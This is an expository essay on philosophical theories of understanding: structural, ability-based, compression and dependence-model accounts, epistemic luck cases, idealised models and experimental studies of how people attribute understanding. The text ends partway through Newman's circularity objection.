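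James Woodward said more exactly what a causal structure must contain. On his view, an explanation must show how the explanandum would have been different if the explanans had been different. The fever example can be drawn as a graph with arrows from the infection to the signals, from the signals to the brain's temperature setting, and from the setting to the temperature. Another arrow runs from the infection to the bacteria in the urine sample, but none runs from those bacteria to the fever. According to the graph, an antibiotic would in time remove the infection, the signals and the fever, while a fever-reducing pill, which acts on the brain's response, would lower the temperature and leave the infection alone. Sitting in a sauna would raise the patient's temperature without infecting her kidney, so no arrow runs from the temperature to the infection. Boiling the urine sample would kill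 the bacteria in it without affecting the patient.

For the fever, the causal form is the best of the three, because it gets both relevance and direction right, and because doctors and patients want to know what they can change. It is less convincing in mathematics, where causes have no obvious role in explanations. Khalifa notes that the notion of cause also fits fundamental physics badly, although derivations from theory seem to explain well there. A structural account of understanding can accept different forms for different subjects, as long as it allows that what a person must grasp will vary too.

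### Grasping a correct explanation

Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, states the structural view in a way that suits nearly all of these theories. He proposes that an explanation is a set of propositions with a certain structure. For Hempel the propositions form an argument, for Salmon they stand in statistical relationships, and for Woodward they describe a causal graph. On his account, someone has scientific understanding of a phenomenon if and only if she grasps a correct scientific explanation of it, which requires grasping both that the propositions are true and that they have that structure.

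Strevens's own theory of explanation is causal, but arguments have a role in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the right sort of deductive argument represents a causal process, and seeing how the conclusion follows from the premises lets a person see how the effect follows from its causes. A reader who works through the four lines about the fever would grasp how the statements are related and use that to grasp what is happening in the patient's body.

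The best argument that grasping goes beyond knowing is Strevens's example about Kepler's laws. He assumes, for simplicity, that Newton's theory of gravitation is correct. A reliable source tells somebody what Newton's laws are, that they are true, and that under certain conditions they entail Kepler's laws. She now knows every proposition in an explanation that would have satisfied Hempel, and she knows that they form a valid argument. But she cannot see how Newton's laws entail Kepler's, so Strevens thinks she does not understand why the planets obey Kepler's laws.

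Telling her the missing steps may not help, because she could accept each of those on trust too, and know more without seeing any better how the steps connect. At some point she has to make an inference herself. Newman, who gives evidence a larger place in understanding than Strevens does, also makes such inferences part of his account.

Strevens does not explain what this grasping is. He calls it direct mental apprehension and suggests that its nature may be the deepest question in philosophy, but he denies that it requires words. Peter Lipton had described a man who plays with an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, and comes to see why planets sometimes appear to move backwards across the sky. The man cannot put this into words and can only show people the model. Lipton concluded that the man understands without having an explanation. Strevens replies that the man does have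 an explanation but is poorly suited to giving it.

On this view, a person's understanding can improve because she has a better explanation. Peter Railton thought that an explanation improves as it traces an event's causes further back, and Strevens thinks that, other things equal, a more abstract causal explanation is deeper. Her understanding can also improve because she grasps the same explanation better. A patient who follows the whole explanation of her fever except how the brain raises the body's temperature understands the fever pretty well, but not perfectly.

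Other philosophers have tried to describe the mind of someone who grasps an explanation. This matters because a theory that explains understanding in terms of grasping, without explaining grasping itself, gives us no way to tell who has grasped what.

### What a person who understands can do

Alison Hills's answer is a list of abilities. Suppose that the patient believes, correctly, that the infection is why she has a fever. To understand why she has it, according to Hills, she must also be able, in suitable circumstances, to:

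- follow an explanation of the fever that somebody else gives her;
- explain the fever in her own words;
- conclude from the infection that she will have, or probably have, a fever;
- pick out the infection as the explanation when she has the information about the fever;
- draw the corresponding conclusion in a similar case;
- give the corresponding explanation in a similar case.

Hills calls this cognitive control. In one of her examples, a person accepts on somebody's word that it is right to give money to charity because we owe help to the very needy, but has only a vague idea of how the second claim relates to the first. She can repeat the sentence with the "because" in it, but she might have no idea whether the same reason applies to giving money to an opera house.

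The last two abilities on the list distinguish understanding from recitation. Suppose a hiker collapses in the midday heat with a temperature of 41 degrees. Someone who has memorized the explanation of fever might offer him a fever-reducing pill because he is hot. Someone who understands the explanation would ask what is heating him, even though the explanation never mentions heatstroke. He has no infection, and his brain has not turned his temperature up. His body's cooling responses are failing to bring it down. The pill blocks a response that is not occurring, so he needs cold water instead.

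Stephen Grimm's account of causal maps helps to explain how people apply their understanding to new cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports his suggestion that such maps are "mobile". The points on them are variables, and a person who grasps the map properly must be able to change the value of one and anticipate what happens to the others. Someone who understands the fever in this way can set the infection to "absent" and the outside temperature to "very high" and see which causal relations still matter. This carries over to new cases because the relations she grasped in the first case are not specific to it.

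On Hills's view, a person understands better the more fully she has these abilities and the more widely she can use them. A nurse who can explain fevers caused by influenza and kidney infections, but not one caused by a medicine, understands fever less well than a colleague who can explain all three. Examiners can also test for the abilities Hills lists. Teachers already test understanding by asking students to answer in their own words and then changing the problem.

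It is less clear that every item belongs on the list. The man with the orrery could probably say when and where Mars will seem to turn back, but he could not explain it in his own words. If he understands, then being able to explain something in one's own words is a common sign of understanding, not a part of it. Strevens makes a similar point against philosophers who think understanding requires the ability to build an explanation from its parts. He thinks many of us understand the tides but lack the mathematics or imagination to construct an explanation of them from the physics of gravity, so this ability is strong evidence of understanding but not necessary for it. The abilities to follow an explanation and to apply it to similar cases survive these objections better, because it is hard to describe anyone who has neither and still understands.

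### Compression

A student who memorised an answer to every question an examiner was likely to ask could pass Hills's tests without understanding much, as long as she was asked only those questions. Wilkenfeld, in *Understanding as Compression*, tries to explain what she would lack. On his account, to understand something is to have a small amount of information about it and a way of generating much more from that information.

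Wilkenfeld's main example comes from teaching logic. Around the time of the first examination, some of his students could perhaps recite more facts about first-order logic than he can. They may have memorised a proof of De Morgan's laws, which runs to 20 or 30 steps in the system he has in mind. He has not memorised it, because he can recreate it from the basic facts, rules and rules of thumb he remembers. He also recalls a fellow graduate student who memorised a whole proof that a system of logic never leads from truths to a falsehood, so that he could write it out quickly in an examination. If the student had forgotten even one trivial step in the middle, he would have been lost, whereas an experienced logician would have filled the gap.

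Wilkenfeld borrows a measure of compression from a statistical theory called minimum description length. To describe some data, one first states a hypothesis about the pattern and then states whatever the pattern leaves out. The total cost is

L(H) + L(D | H)

where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis and L(D | H) is the length of the data when one describes them with its help. Take a string of a thousand digits that alternates between 0 and 1, except that three of the digits are wrong. Writing out the string takes a thousand symbols. "Start with 0 and alternate" takes a few words, and a list of the three exceptions takes a few more. A random string would have no such short description, because it contains no regularity to exploit.

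One person understands a thing better than another, in a given context, to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from a more minimal, accurate description. Wilkenfeld adds that she must have some sense of which information is useful. When he comes home late and tells his six-year-old daughter that a meeting ran long, she has some understanding of why he was late. His wife understands it better because she has sat through such meetings and can work out from the same few words what probably held this one up and what mood he is in. Likewise, the fever patient's doctor can work out more than the patient can from the words "kidney infection".

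This accounts for transfer, since a short rule that generates the old cases will usually generate new ones too. It also explains why we should want to understand things and not merely remember them. Measurements contain random errors, and a curve complicated enough to pass through every point reproduces the errors along with the pattern. Wilkenfeld's example has 22 data points that lie roughly on a quadratic curve. A tenth-degree curve can fit them more closely, but it will predict new points worse. He accepts the awkward consequence that if we wanted to understand only those 22 points, the tenth-degree curve would give us more understanding than the quadratic together with a list of its errors.

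A more serious difficulty is that short descriptions need not explain. "When the barometer falls, a storm is coming" compresses a great deal of information about weather, and a sailor could use it to make useful predictions for years while understanding very little about storms. Wilkenfeld can reply that the context determines what kind of information counts, and that when we want an explanation, we need causal information. That seems right, but it makes the account depend mostly on causal structure. Compression would describe how a finite mind holds such a structure, and we would need something else to determine which structures are worth holding.

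### Models of what depends on what

Finnur Dellsén proposes such a restriction in *Beyond Explanation*, where he argues that a person understands a phenomenon if and only if she grasps a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of the dependence relations it stands in. A model here is any body of information that somebody interprets as representing something, whether a metal model of DNA or a set of equations. The falling barometer is not a model of the storm in the required sense because the storm does not depend on the barometer.

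Dependence is broader than causation. Xanthippe became a widow because her husband Socrates died, but his death did not cause her widowhood in the way that the hemlock caused his death. A theorem may depend on an axiom in yet another way. Dellsén can therefore keep what is attractive in Woodward's graphs and apply it to subjects that don't involve causes.

Understanding increases with a model's accuracy and comprehensiveness, but the two can conflict. A doctor might make her model of fever less comprehensive by leaving out the details of individual immune cells, or less accurate by treating all patients' brains as identical. Either simplification can improve her understanding overall if it improves the other quality enough. How much detail she needs depends on the context. For example, a physician and an ecologist who both want to understand human mating need models of quite different things.

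A model can also contain the information that one thing does not depend on another. The patient understands her fever better if she knows it has nothing to do with the heating in her bedroom. Earlier accounts of explanation tend to leave out such negative information, because we seldom mention irrelevant factors when we explain something. But people spend a good deal of effort on factors that make no difference, so such information seems well worth including.

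Dellsén argues, against Strevens, that there can be understanding without explanation. He starts from Kvanvig's example of an electron that may go left or right, each with a probability of one half, where nothing in the system determines which. Kvanvig says that if the electron goes left, there is no explanation of why it went left rather than right, but a physicist can still understand the system perfectly well. Dellsén adds that the physicist understands the system better once she learns that the outcome depends on nothing else.

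Khalifa rejects the example on two grounds. First, someone who thinks all understanding is explanatory can still say that the physicist understands why the system behaves as it does but not why the electron went left. Second, there may be an explanation of the electron's path. Khalifa cites Railton's account of why a uranium nucleus decays, in which a physicist derives from a law the probability that the nucleus will decay during some interval, and then adds that it did. The probability is part of the explanation although it did not make the decay certain. Dellsén answers with a case in which the electron was a trillion times more likely to go right but went left. Learning the odds would make its path more surprising, which would be odd if the odds helped explain it.

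He also gives an example that doesn't involve chance. The fine-structure constant, about 1/137, measures the strength of electromagnetic forces, and no accepted theory explains its value. If nothing explains it, a physicist who found this out would understand electromagnetism better than a colleague who was still looking for the reason. Strevens could reply with his distinction between understanding why something is so and "understanding with", which is being able to use a theory to explain other things. If general relativity is a fundamental theory, nobody understands why it is true, but physicists understand a great deal with it. Someone who knows that the constant has no explanation can perhaps explain other things better, because they have stopped looking for a cause that does not exist.

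The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of understanding. Dellsén is writing about understanding a phenomenon, and he accepts that understanding why something is so involves an explanation. His account mostly adds to what a person has to take in to understand an explanation, since she should know what the explanandum does not depend on as well as what it does.

### Tidy stories that are false

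A common worry about structural accounts is that they allow a coherent but false explanation to count as understanding. The old theory that stress and acid cause stomach ulcers fits together well. If understanding means seeing how things fit together, the doctors who believed that theory might seem to have understood their patients' ulcers.

None of these philosophers accepts that conclusion in its simple form. Kvanvig and Hills both make truth a requirement of understanding. Dellsén makes accuracy one of his two measures, so on his view a tidy model of the wrong dependence relations gives little understanding. His account does not require evidence, and he argues elsewhere that understanding does not need it. Wilkenfeld requires an accurate description but is the least committed to that requirement, since he says that anyone persuaded that falsehoods can give understanding may remove it.

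Strevens discusses creationists who believe that a great flood carved the Grand Canyon in about a year. He supposes that their story describes a possible causal process and that they follow every step of it. He still denies that they understand how the canyon was formed ("Surely not"), because the story is false. He allows that they do understand in a narrow sense of the word, since they follow something that would explain the canyon if it were true. But he cannot think of an ordinary conversation in which one could say so without a great many qualifications.

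A requirement of truth creates a difficulty, because scientists explain things with models they know to be false. The standard model of an ideal gas, for example, has no long-range forces between molecules, although real molecules attract one another. Strevens's solution is to interpret such false assumptions as claims about what makes no difference to the phenomenon being explained. When physicists use the ideal gas model to explain why gases roughly obey Boyle's law, he takes them to be claiming that long-range forces make no difference to the law's holding approximately, which is true. Similarly, biologists who assume an infinite population are claiming that the population's size made no difference to the spread of a trait. By the same standard, economists who assume that people are perfectly rational give a correct explanation only if people's actual irrationality makes no difference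 to the outcome, and Strevens remarks that in many cases this is far from obvious.

Newton's theory of gravitation is harder to treat this way, because Newton thought the force of gravity was real. An engineer who uses the theory today can treat the force as a simplification and claim only that Einstein's corrections make no difference to her satellite's orbit. Newton can get more credit on Dellsén's account, which assesses a whole model by degrees rather than the truth of one claim. In Newton's model, a planet's path depends on the sun's mass and the planet's distance from the sun, and hardly at all on what the planet is made of. Physicists still accept all of that. Einstein understood the orbits better, because Newton was wrong about how the sun's mass affects the planet, but Newton had most of the dependence relations right.

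## Can one understand without good evidence?

Kvanvig imagines someone who has learned from a history book why the Comanche dominated the southern plains of North America from the late seventeenth century to the late nineteenth. All her beliefs about their dominance are true, and she can answer any question about it from memory, without guessing. But most books on the subject might have been wrong, and she had no reason to prefer the accurate one she picked up. Kvanvig thinks she understands the Comanche's dominance even if her beliefs about it are too lucky to count as knowledge.

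*Folk Attributions of Understanding* (Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo) sets out his argument. To know a body of information, a person has to know a number of the truths in it. To know a truth, she needs a non-accidental connection between her mind and the world. Understanding does not require a non-accidental connection, so she can understand a body of information without knowing it.

The dispute is about the claim that understanding needs no such connection. On Kvanvig's theory, true beliefs amount to understanding when they are internally organised in the right way, which places no restriction on where the beliefs came from. He offers the Comanche reader as separate support for the claim.

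### Two kinds of luck

The story does not specify how the reader was lucky. In Grimm's version, somebody wrote the book as a joke, did no research and happened to get everything right. In another version, a careful historian wrote it, but the other books on the shelf were full of rumours and the reader could easily have taken one of those. Pritchard holds that the reader understands only in the second version.

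Pritchard distinguishes two kinds of luck, which philosophers usually illustrate with sheep and barns. In the first example, a man sees a rock shaped like a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, but it is hidden behind the rock. Pritchard calls this intervening luck, because something has come between the belief and the fact. In the second, a man sees a real barn and believes it is a barn, unaware that the other "barns" nearby are only painted fronts. Pritchard calls this environmental luck. Nothing has come between the man's belief and the fact, but he could easily have been looking at a fake. Pritchard thinks that both kinds of luck rule out knowledge but only intervening luck rules out understanding.

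The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Pritchard often makes the point with a house fire, much like the one in Khalifa's costume party story. The owner asks a real fire officer what caused the fire and gets the right answer. Everyone else nearby is in costume and would have told him something false. Pritchard says the owner understands why his house burned down, but would not if he had asked someone in costume who happened to give the right answer.

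Newman disagrees about intervening luck. He describes two students, Bob and Bob*, who have the same true beliefs about why muons reach the ground. Bob learned the explanation from a trustworthy textbook, while Bob* learned it from a prankster's book in which everything else is wrong. Newman thinks they understand equally well, though only Bob knows. He argues that when we ask whether someone understands why a car won't start, we care whether their beliefs form a correct explanation and hardly think about justification.

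Two other philosophers try to explain why people feel that Bob* lacks something. Kevin Morris suggests that we are thinking of the author. Someone who writes a true history as a joke does not understand it, because he does not accept what he writes, but his reader does accept it. Yasha Rohwer points out that in Pritchard's examples every belief comes from the same bad source. Suppose instead that the fever patient learned about the infection from her doctor, about the chemical signals from a textbook, and about the brain's response from a hoax website that got this one thing right. It is much harder to deny that she understands her fever.

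These examples count against the view that understanding is knowledge, but they do not show that anyone can understand without good evidence. Bob* has no reason to distrust his book, and Newman says that his beliefs are well-founded by Conee and Feldman's standards. An evidentialist could therefore require justified true belief instead of knowledge, and agree that Bob* understands. Kvanvig himself says that the beliefs that make up understanding must be justified from the believer's point of view. The examples are a bigger problem for Khalifa, whose standard for good understanding is a belief that could not easily have been false.

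One of Kvanvig's examples comes closer to removing the evidence. The philosopher Richard Foley imagined a "Swampman" that a lightning strike assembles by chance from particles in a swamp, with true beliefs about nearly everything. Foley thought this creature would know a great deal, but Kvanvig thinks it would have understanding without knowledge. It has never read a book or made an observation, but if the lightning also gave it apparent memories of doing so, Conee and Feldman could count those memories as evidence.

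### Alice, Bernie and Carrie

Dellsén, in *Understanding without Justification or Belief*, gives a more careful example of understanding without justification. Alice, a middle-school student, has failed every assignment this year. When she first encounters geometry, she proves Pythagoras's theorem without help from a teacher or a book. This attempt feels no different to her from her earlier failures, so she has good reason to think it has failed too, and she is not justified in believing the theorem or trusting her proof. Dellsén thinks she clearly understands the theorem, because she sees how each step follows from the ones before.

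Bernie is a retired mechanic whose newspaper has warned him not to believe anything a certain confidence man says. The man's car breaks down outside Bernie's house. The man accurately describes how it behaved, and Bernie correctly diagnoses a broken timing belt. Bernie is not justified in believing the diagnosis, because it rests entirely on the word of someone he knows he should not trust, but Dellsén thinks he still understands what is wrong with the car.

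Dellsén explains how to construct more examples like these. One starts with someone who understands something, then adds evidence that is not part of the explanation but makes it unreasonable for her to believe the explanation. Alice's bad marks, for instance, are not part of any proof, and the man's criminal record has nothing to do with timing belts.

A natural objection is that grasping an explanation always gives a person some reason to believe it, and that in these examples other evidence merely defeats that reason. Dellsén replies that a belief whose justification has been defeated is not justified. He also distinguishes the Bernie example from one of Alison Hills's, in which a reader of a good history book correctly concludes that Napoleon was a great leader. The reader still believes this after a trusted teacher, who irrationally dislikes Napoleon, denies it. The teacher's word is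 evidence for the opposite conclusion, so one could say that it only outweighs the reader's evidence. But the warning about the confidence man stops his story from supporting anything, without suggesting that the belt is sound.

Alice is a good counterexample to the claim that understanding requires justified belief, because she has no reason to trust her own judgment of proofs. She is a weaker counterexample to the claim that understanding requires evidence, because the whole proof is in front of her and she can see that each step follows.

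Bernie has no good evidence about this car, but it is less obvious that he understands why it stopped. He knows that if the car behaved as the man says, the timing belt has probably failed. A sensible mechanic who hadn't yet looked under the bonnet would say that, but would be reluctant to say "I understand why your car broke down". Dellsén could reply that people can understand something without being in a position to say so, but then what we would naturally say no longer gives the example much support.

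Dellsén also argues that understanding does not require belief. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher L. J. Cohen. To believe something is to be disposed to feel that it is true, while to accept it is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise. A defence lawyer may accept, for the purposes of her work, that her client is innocent without feeling that he is. In Dellsén's example, a physicist named Carrie lives in a world where string theory is true. She is a leading expert on the theory and uses it to explain many phenomena, but she has doubts about its methods and does not believe that it is even approximately true. Dellsén says she understands the fundamental structure of her world at least as well as a colleague who believes the theory.

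Park (2018), in *Understanding without Justification and Belief?*, lists unwelcome consequences of this view. One is Moore's paradox, the oddity of saying "It is raining, but I don't believe it". Carrie would apparently have to say, "This is why particles behave as they do, but I don't believe it." Another is that nobody could infer anything about the world from what they understand. The second seems overstated if understanding also requires truth, since whatever follows from a truth is true. But Carrie would have no reason to rely on the inference, and people usually want to understand things partly so that they can rely on what they infer.

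Evidence may still determine whether she ought to accept the theory at all. Dellsén (2019), in *Rational Understanding*, asks when the commitment involved in understanding is appropriate, and separates this from the question of what understanding is. He has also argued that science progresses when understanding increases, with or without justification. *Understanding and scientific progress* replies that each of his three examples of such progress can be read in two ways, neither of which supports him.

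### Replies to the luck cases

Grimm answered Kvanvig in 2006 with his own example. Becky sees a blacksmith's hammer hit a chestnut on an anvil, and the chestnut shatters. She concludes that the blow shattered it. The blacksmith usually heats the anvil until the chestnuts explode, and for fun he grazes each one with his hammer just as it is due to explode. This time he has forgotten to heat the anvil, so the blow really is the cause. Grimm thinks Becky neither knows nor understands why the chestnut shattered.

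Someone who shares Kvanvig's intuition about the Comanche reader may not share Grimm's about Becky, but Grimm later gave a reply that does not depend on such intuitions. Alvin Goldman and John Hawthorne point out that "know" has a weak sense, in which someone knows the answer to a question if she believes the right answer, however she came by it. Suppose each child in a class gets a book that names a different city as the capital of Austria. In the weak sense, the child whose book says "Vienna" knows the capital. If we say the Comanche reader understands because she answers our questions correctly, then by the same lenient standard she also knows. The example would then show that understanding tolerates some luck, but it would not show that understanding differs from knowledge.

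Grimm also compares understanding with know-how. If Paul can fix your computer, he knows how to fix it, even if he learned by a fluke. Understanding could be the same kind of knowledge, which we judge by the ability and not by how it was acquired. Pavese, Henne and Beddor (2023), in *Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action*, weaken the comparison. They describe cases in which luck seems to undermine know-how too, and report experiments in which people shared that judgment.

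Khalifa replies that understanding requires a reliable ability to evaluate explanations. If the Comanche reader had that ability, she could probably have told the accurate book from the others, and she would not have reached the truth by mere luck. If she lacks it, she resembles Tommy at the costume party, who would have believed any explanation a real firefighter gave him. On Khalifa's scale she still has minimal understanding, but she understands less well than someone who could have rejected the bad books.

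This is plausible for Bob*. If someone asks him a follow-up question, such as why the clocks on navigation satellites need correcting, he will repeat whatever nonsense the prankster wrote about clocks. It is less plausible for the Comanche reader, because Kvanvig stipulates that she answers every question correctly. Anyone who says she understands less must base that claim on something other than her answers.

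A philosopher who agrees with Paulina Sliwa that all understanding is knowing can say instead that the lucky reader understands the explanation but not why the Comanche dominated the plains. She knows what the book claims and can see how better horsemanship would help a people win wars over open country, but she does not know that it helped the Comanche. The intuition that she understands something would then be correct, but it would be about the explanation rather than the history.

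An evidentialist who replies this way concedes part of the structural view, namely that understanding an explanation consists in seeing how its parts fit together and that a person can do this without good evidence that the explanation is true. But the evidentialist can still hold that even this understanding depends on some evidence. The reader sees how horsemanship would help because of what she already knows about horses, distances and fighting, and without that background she could only repeat the sentence. The evidentialist can also hold that understanding why something happened takes more than seeing how an explanation of it would work. Structural theorists such as Strevens agree, since they also require the explanation to be correct. The two sides still disagree about whether grasping a correct explanation is enough or whether the person also needs reasons to think it is correct.

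### What Priestley lacked

According to the phlogiston theory, a candle goes out under a glass jar because the air in the jar can absorb only so much of the phlogiston that the candle gives off. In the 1770s Joseph Priestley produced a gas, now called oxygen, in which candles burned brilliantly. He concluded that it was air with no phlogiston in it, which could therefore absorb a great deal. The explanation is coherent, and he had experiments to support it, but he did not understand why candles burn.

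Priestley did not understand why candles burn because his theory was false. Better evidence of the kind he had, such as twenty more experiments that seemed to confirm the theory, would not have helped. If phlogiston had existed, he would have understood burning with the same beliefs and the same experiments. By the time he died in 1804, most chemists had abandoned phlogiston and the evidence against it was strong. He had become less reasonable in defending it, but he did not understand burning any less than before, because he had never understood it. Priestley's case is therefore a counterexample only to theories on which a coherent story is enough for understanding.

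To test whether understanding requires evidence, we need someone who has the true theory but no evidence for it. Suppose an apprentice in 1770 dreams that burning things combine with part of the air, and wakes up convinced. At first she is like the neighbour who guessed at the patient's kidneys. Then she works out that her idea would explain why the candle goes out under the jar, and why metals get heavier when heated in air. She now seems to understand burning, but she also has some evidence, because her idea accounts for things she and others have observed. People who grasp how an explanation works usually gain some reason to believe it, so examples of understanding without evidence are hard to construct, and Dellsén has to bring in bad marks and a confidence man to cancel that reason out.

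Grimm, following Wesley Salmon, calls what Priestley achieved subjective understanding. A person has it if she grasps an account of the world that fits with the rest of what she believes. She has objective understanding if the account is also more or less correct. In one of Grimm's examples, a shaman in the coffee shop believes that he spilled the woman's coffee by willing it. People have always humoured him, so he has good but misleading reasons to think he has such powers. He also sees that, on his theory, the coffee would have stayed in the cup if he hadn't willed it to spill. He has only subjective understanding. For Grimm, objective understanding requires both that the account is correct and that the person accepts it in a way appropriate to her evidence, so to that extent he sides with the evidentialists.

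### Theories that everyone knows are false

Idealised theories challenge the claims that understanding requires truth and that it requires evidence. The ideal gas law assumes that gas molecules do not attract one another. This is false, so nobody can know it, yet physicists seem to understand gases better with the law than without it. An evidentialist has to say what the physicists have evidence for, and a structural theorist has to explain how grasping the structure of a fictional gas helps anyone understand a real one.

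Catherine Elgin concludes that understanding can include false claims, even central ones. Strictly speaking, she says, a seven-year-old who thinks that humans descended from apes is wrong, because humans and the other great apes descended from a common ancestor that was not an ape. But the child has some grasp of evolution and understands more than someone who thinks humans did not evolve. Copernicus was wrong that the earth moves round the sun in a circle, and Kepler improved on him with an ellipse. Astronomers no longer say without qualification that the earth goes round the sun, because they describe how the two move relative to each other. Elgin thinks each theory gave people a better understanding of the planets than the one before, and that an account which requires truth cannot explain this improvement.

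Elgin still gives evidence a role. Dellsén quotes her as saying that understanding is "responsive to evidence". Her position is nearly the reverse of his, since he requires approximate truth but no evidence. For her, a claim need only be true enough for the purpose, but scientists have to test it to find out whether it is.

Pritchard answers that a scientist who uses the ideal gas law accepts it as a useful fiction, so she need not believe anything false. A physicist who took the law as literally true would understand gases worse. Pritchard's answer fits well with Strevens's view that the false assumptions are really claims about what makes no difference. It also lets evidentialists identify something that scientists know. By measuring real gases, physicists have learned that the law is accurate at low pressures and inaccurate when a gas is close to turning into a liquid. They have excellent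 evidence about when they can neglect the attraction between molecules, but none that it is absent. The philosopher Will Fleisher has defended simplified explanations of machine-learning models on similar grounds.

The answer does not cover all of Elgin's examples, because Copernicus and the child believe what they say. For them, as for Newton, it seems better to say that a partly false theory can contain a good deal of truth. Copernicus was right that the earth moves and that its motion explains why the other planets sometimes appear to go backwards. Elgin's examples make it hard to argue that understanding requires strict truth, but most of them are compatible with requiring approximate truth.

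### How people use the words

Philosophers on both sides appeal to what we would say about Becky or the Comanche reader. Wilkenfeld and colleagues asked non-philosophers. In their first experiment, 154 American adults recruited online each read one of four versions of Grimm's chestnut story. In every version, Becky believes that the hammer blow made the chestnut explode. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed either that she "knows" or that she "understands" why it exploded.

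| Version | Actual cause | How Becky formed her belief | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The hammer, as usual | She saw it | High |
| Lucky environment | The hammer, though usually the heat | She saw it | High |
| Matching hallucination | The hammer, as usual | A plant made her hallucinate exactly what was happening | Near the midpoint |
| False belief | The heat, as usual | She saw the hammer fall just after the explosion | Low |

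In each version, the ratings for the two words did not differ significantly. Ratings were also not significantly lower in the lucky environment than in the ordinary version. In a second experiment, the researchers gave 46 people one of the two luck stories and asked each person about both words, in case a direct comparison would reveal a difference, but it did not. They found no sign in any of their luck cases, including a version of the Swampman, that people were more willing to attribute understanding than knowledge.

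Kvanvig was therefore right that ordinary speakers say a lucky observer understands, and Grimm was right that they also say the observer knows. The results don't support Pritchard's claim that environmental luck destroys knowledge but not understanding. The experiments in *Knowledge and Luck* suggest why Becky's luck at the anvil hardly mattered. Luck that changed the reason a belief was true strongly affected people's judgments, but luck that only threatened to make the belief false had surprisingly little effect.

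The researchers excluded another 132 people from the first experiment for answering comprehension questions incorrectly, though they report that including them would not have changed the pattern. Finding no difference in small groups also does not show that none exists. A much larger study of a related question, *Registered Replication Report*, tested 4,724 people in 19 regions with three stories. It found that people are less willing to attribute knowledge when a justified belief is true by luck, although the earlier experiment it repeated had found no such effect. Because it tested judgments about knowledge, it does not show whether a larger study would find a difference between attributions of knowledge and understanding.

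The same team did find a difference between the words when they varied how much a person could explain. Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo (2015), in *Depth and deference*, described a man who has heard that general relativity explains some oddities in Mercury's orbit but can say nothing more about it. People were more willing to say that he knows why the oddities occur than that he understands why. In another experiment, 99 people followed a student who learned in stages how an asteroid killed off the dinosaurs. At first he had no idea, then he knew only that an asteroid was responsible, then he learned about the dust and the dying plants, and finally he could explain the whole mechanism. Ratings for both words rose at each stage, but from the second stage on, ratings for understanding were lower than ratings for knowledge.

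Two further experiments, with 65 and 47 participants, used stories about eight people with increasing insight into why an "X" had appeared on a computer screen. Ratings of understanding predicted whether participants would turn to someone for help with a computer problem better than ratings of knowledge did. In the first of these experiments, the average correlations were 0.74 for understanding and 0.68 for knowledge. For the narrow question of how to make an "X" appear, both ratings predicted equally well, with correlations of about 0.86. The researchers suggest that people use "understands" partly to pick out experts. The correlations fit that idea but cannot establish it, since a person who can explain more would be rated higher both on understanding and as someone to consult anyway.

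Such experiments can show that most people disagree with a philosopher who says "we would all deny that she understands." They cannot settle what understanding is, because ordinary speakers may be using one word for several achievements, and theorists may have good reason to separate them. The hallucinating Becky has a true belief and can follow the explanation as well as the ordinary Becky can, yet people gave her much lower ratings. This counts against the view that ordinary speakers look only for a grasp of a correct explanation. But it doesn't support Conee and Feldman's theory, on which both Beckys have the same evidence because things look exactly the same to them. People seem to care whether the event itself led Becky to her belief. Researchers would have to ask them about Bernie to find out whether they also care about evidence.

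## Is knowing a well-supported explanation enough?

In Newman's example, Bill is in the same physics class as the lucky Bob* and knows every definition in the explanation of why muons reach the ground. He can define proper time, say that an inertial reference frame is one in which Newton's laws hold, and do the arithmetic. But he does not know how an inertial frame differs from any other kind. He has never considered what it would mean to measure the interval between two events from different places, and he could not derive the formula for the muon's longer life from the equations that lead to it.

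Bill can still have excellent evidence. Suppose his textbook is reliable, and he has also read that physicists counted muons on a mountain and at sea level and found about as many survivors as the formula predicts. According to EU, the principle that understanding why something is so consists in knowing an explanation of it, Bill understands why muons reach the ground. But suppose someone asks him how the muon can cover the 100 kilometres to the ground when, for an observer travelling with it, it lives only 2.2 microseconds. For that observer, the distance is shorter by the same factor of about 150, which leaves roughly 660 metres. Bill could not work this out from his definitions. Newman concludes that Bill knows the explanation but does not understand it.

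A defender of EU can argue that Bill does not know the explanation, because knowing one requires seeing how the underlying principles produce each step. Newman answers that this standard would demand too much of knowers in general. If knowing that a bird is a scarlet tanager required knowing what explains its markings, a bird-watcher would need to know some evolutionary biology. She would then need to know the principles that explain the biology, and so on without end.

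This regress is easier to stop than Newman allows. It arises only if every piece of knowledge requires knowing what explains it, but a defender of EU can limit the requirement to knowledge of explanations. The bird-watcher claims to know what the bird is, not why it looks that way, so the requirement does not apply to her. A physicist has to know how the constant speed of light leads to the muon's longer life, but not why the speed of light is constant. The harder question for EU is whether Bill could meet the requirement just by memorizing more sentences.

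### Do people who understand compare explanations?

Newman next objects that EU makes understanding too intellectual. His objection concerns BB*, the condition he added to EU to exclude students who have no idea what a reference frame is. Under BB*, a person knows an explanation only if it seems to her to be the best explanation of her evidence. An explanation can be the best only in comparison with others, so Newman infers that she has to compare them. But plenty of people understand why the Titanic sank without ever asking whether the real cause was the order to reverse the engines, the lack of binoculars in the crow's nest, or the captain's decision to steam through an ice field at 22 knots.

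The philosopher Kevin McCain has proposed a weaker condition, that the explanation would seem best to the person if she reflected. Newman thinks this is still too strong, because someone can follow the explanation about the rivets without being able to assess any alternatives.

The objection confuses two things that need explaining, the person's evidence and the sinking of the ship. Conee and Feldman's "best explanation" is an explanation of the person's own experiences. Suppose a girl reads about the rivets in a good encyclopedia. Her evidence is that the encyclopedia contains this account, and the best explanation of her evidence is that its writers had investigated the matter. She may need some reason to think that they were not careless or joking, but she does not need a view about the binoculars. If an engineer examines the wreck, however, her evidence is split seams and missing rivet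 heads, so rival explanations of the sinking are also rival explanations of her evidence. It doesn't seem excessive to expect her to compare them.

Khalifa can answer the objection more simply. On his theory, a person can have minimal understanding without comparing anything, and comparison improves that understanding. This fits the example well, since a historian who has considered the binoculars and the ship's speed understands the disaster better than the girl does.

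### Must one understand an explanation before judging it?

Newman's last objection is that EU is circular. His argument goes as follows:

- A person understands why the ship sank only if she knows the explanation.
- She knows the explanation only if she has judged it better than its rivals.
- She can judge it better than its rivals only if she already understands it.

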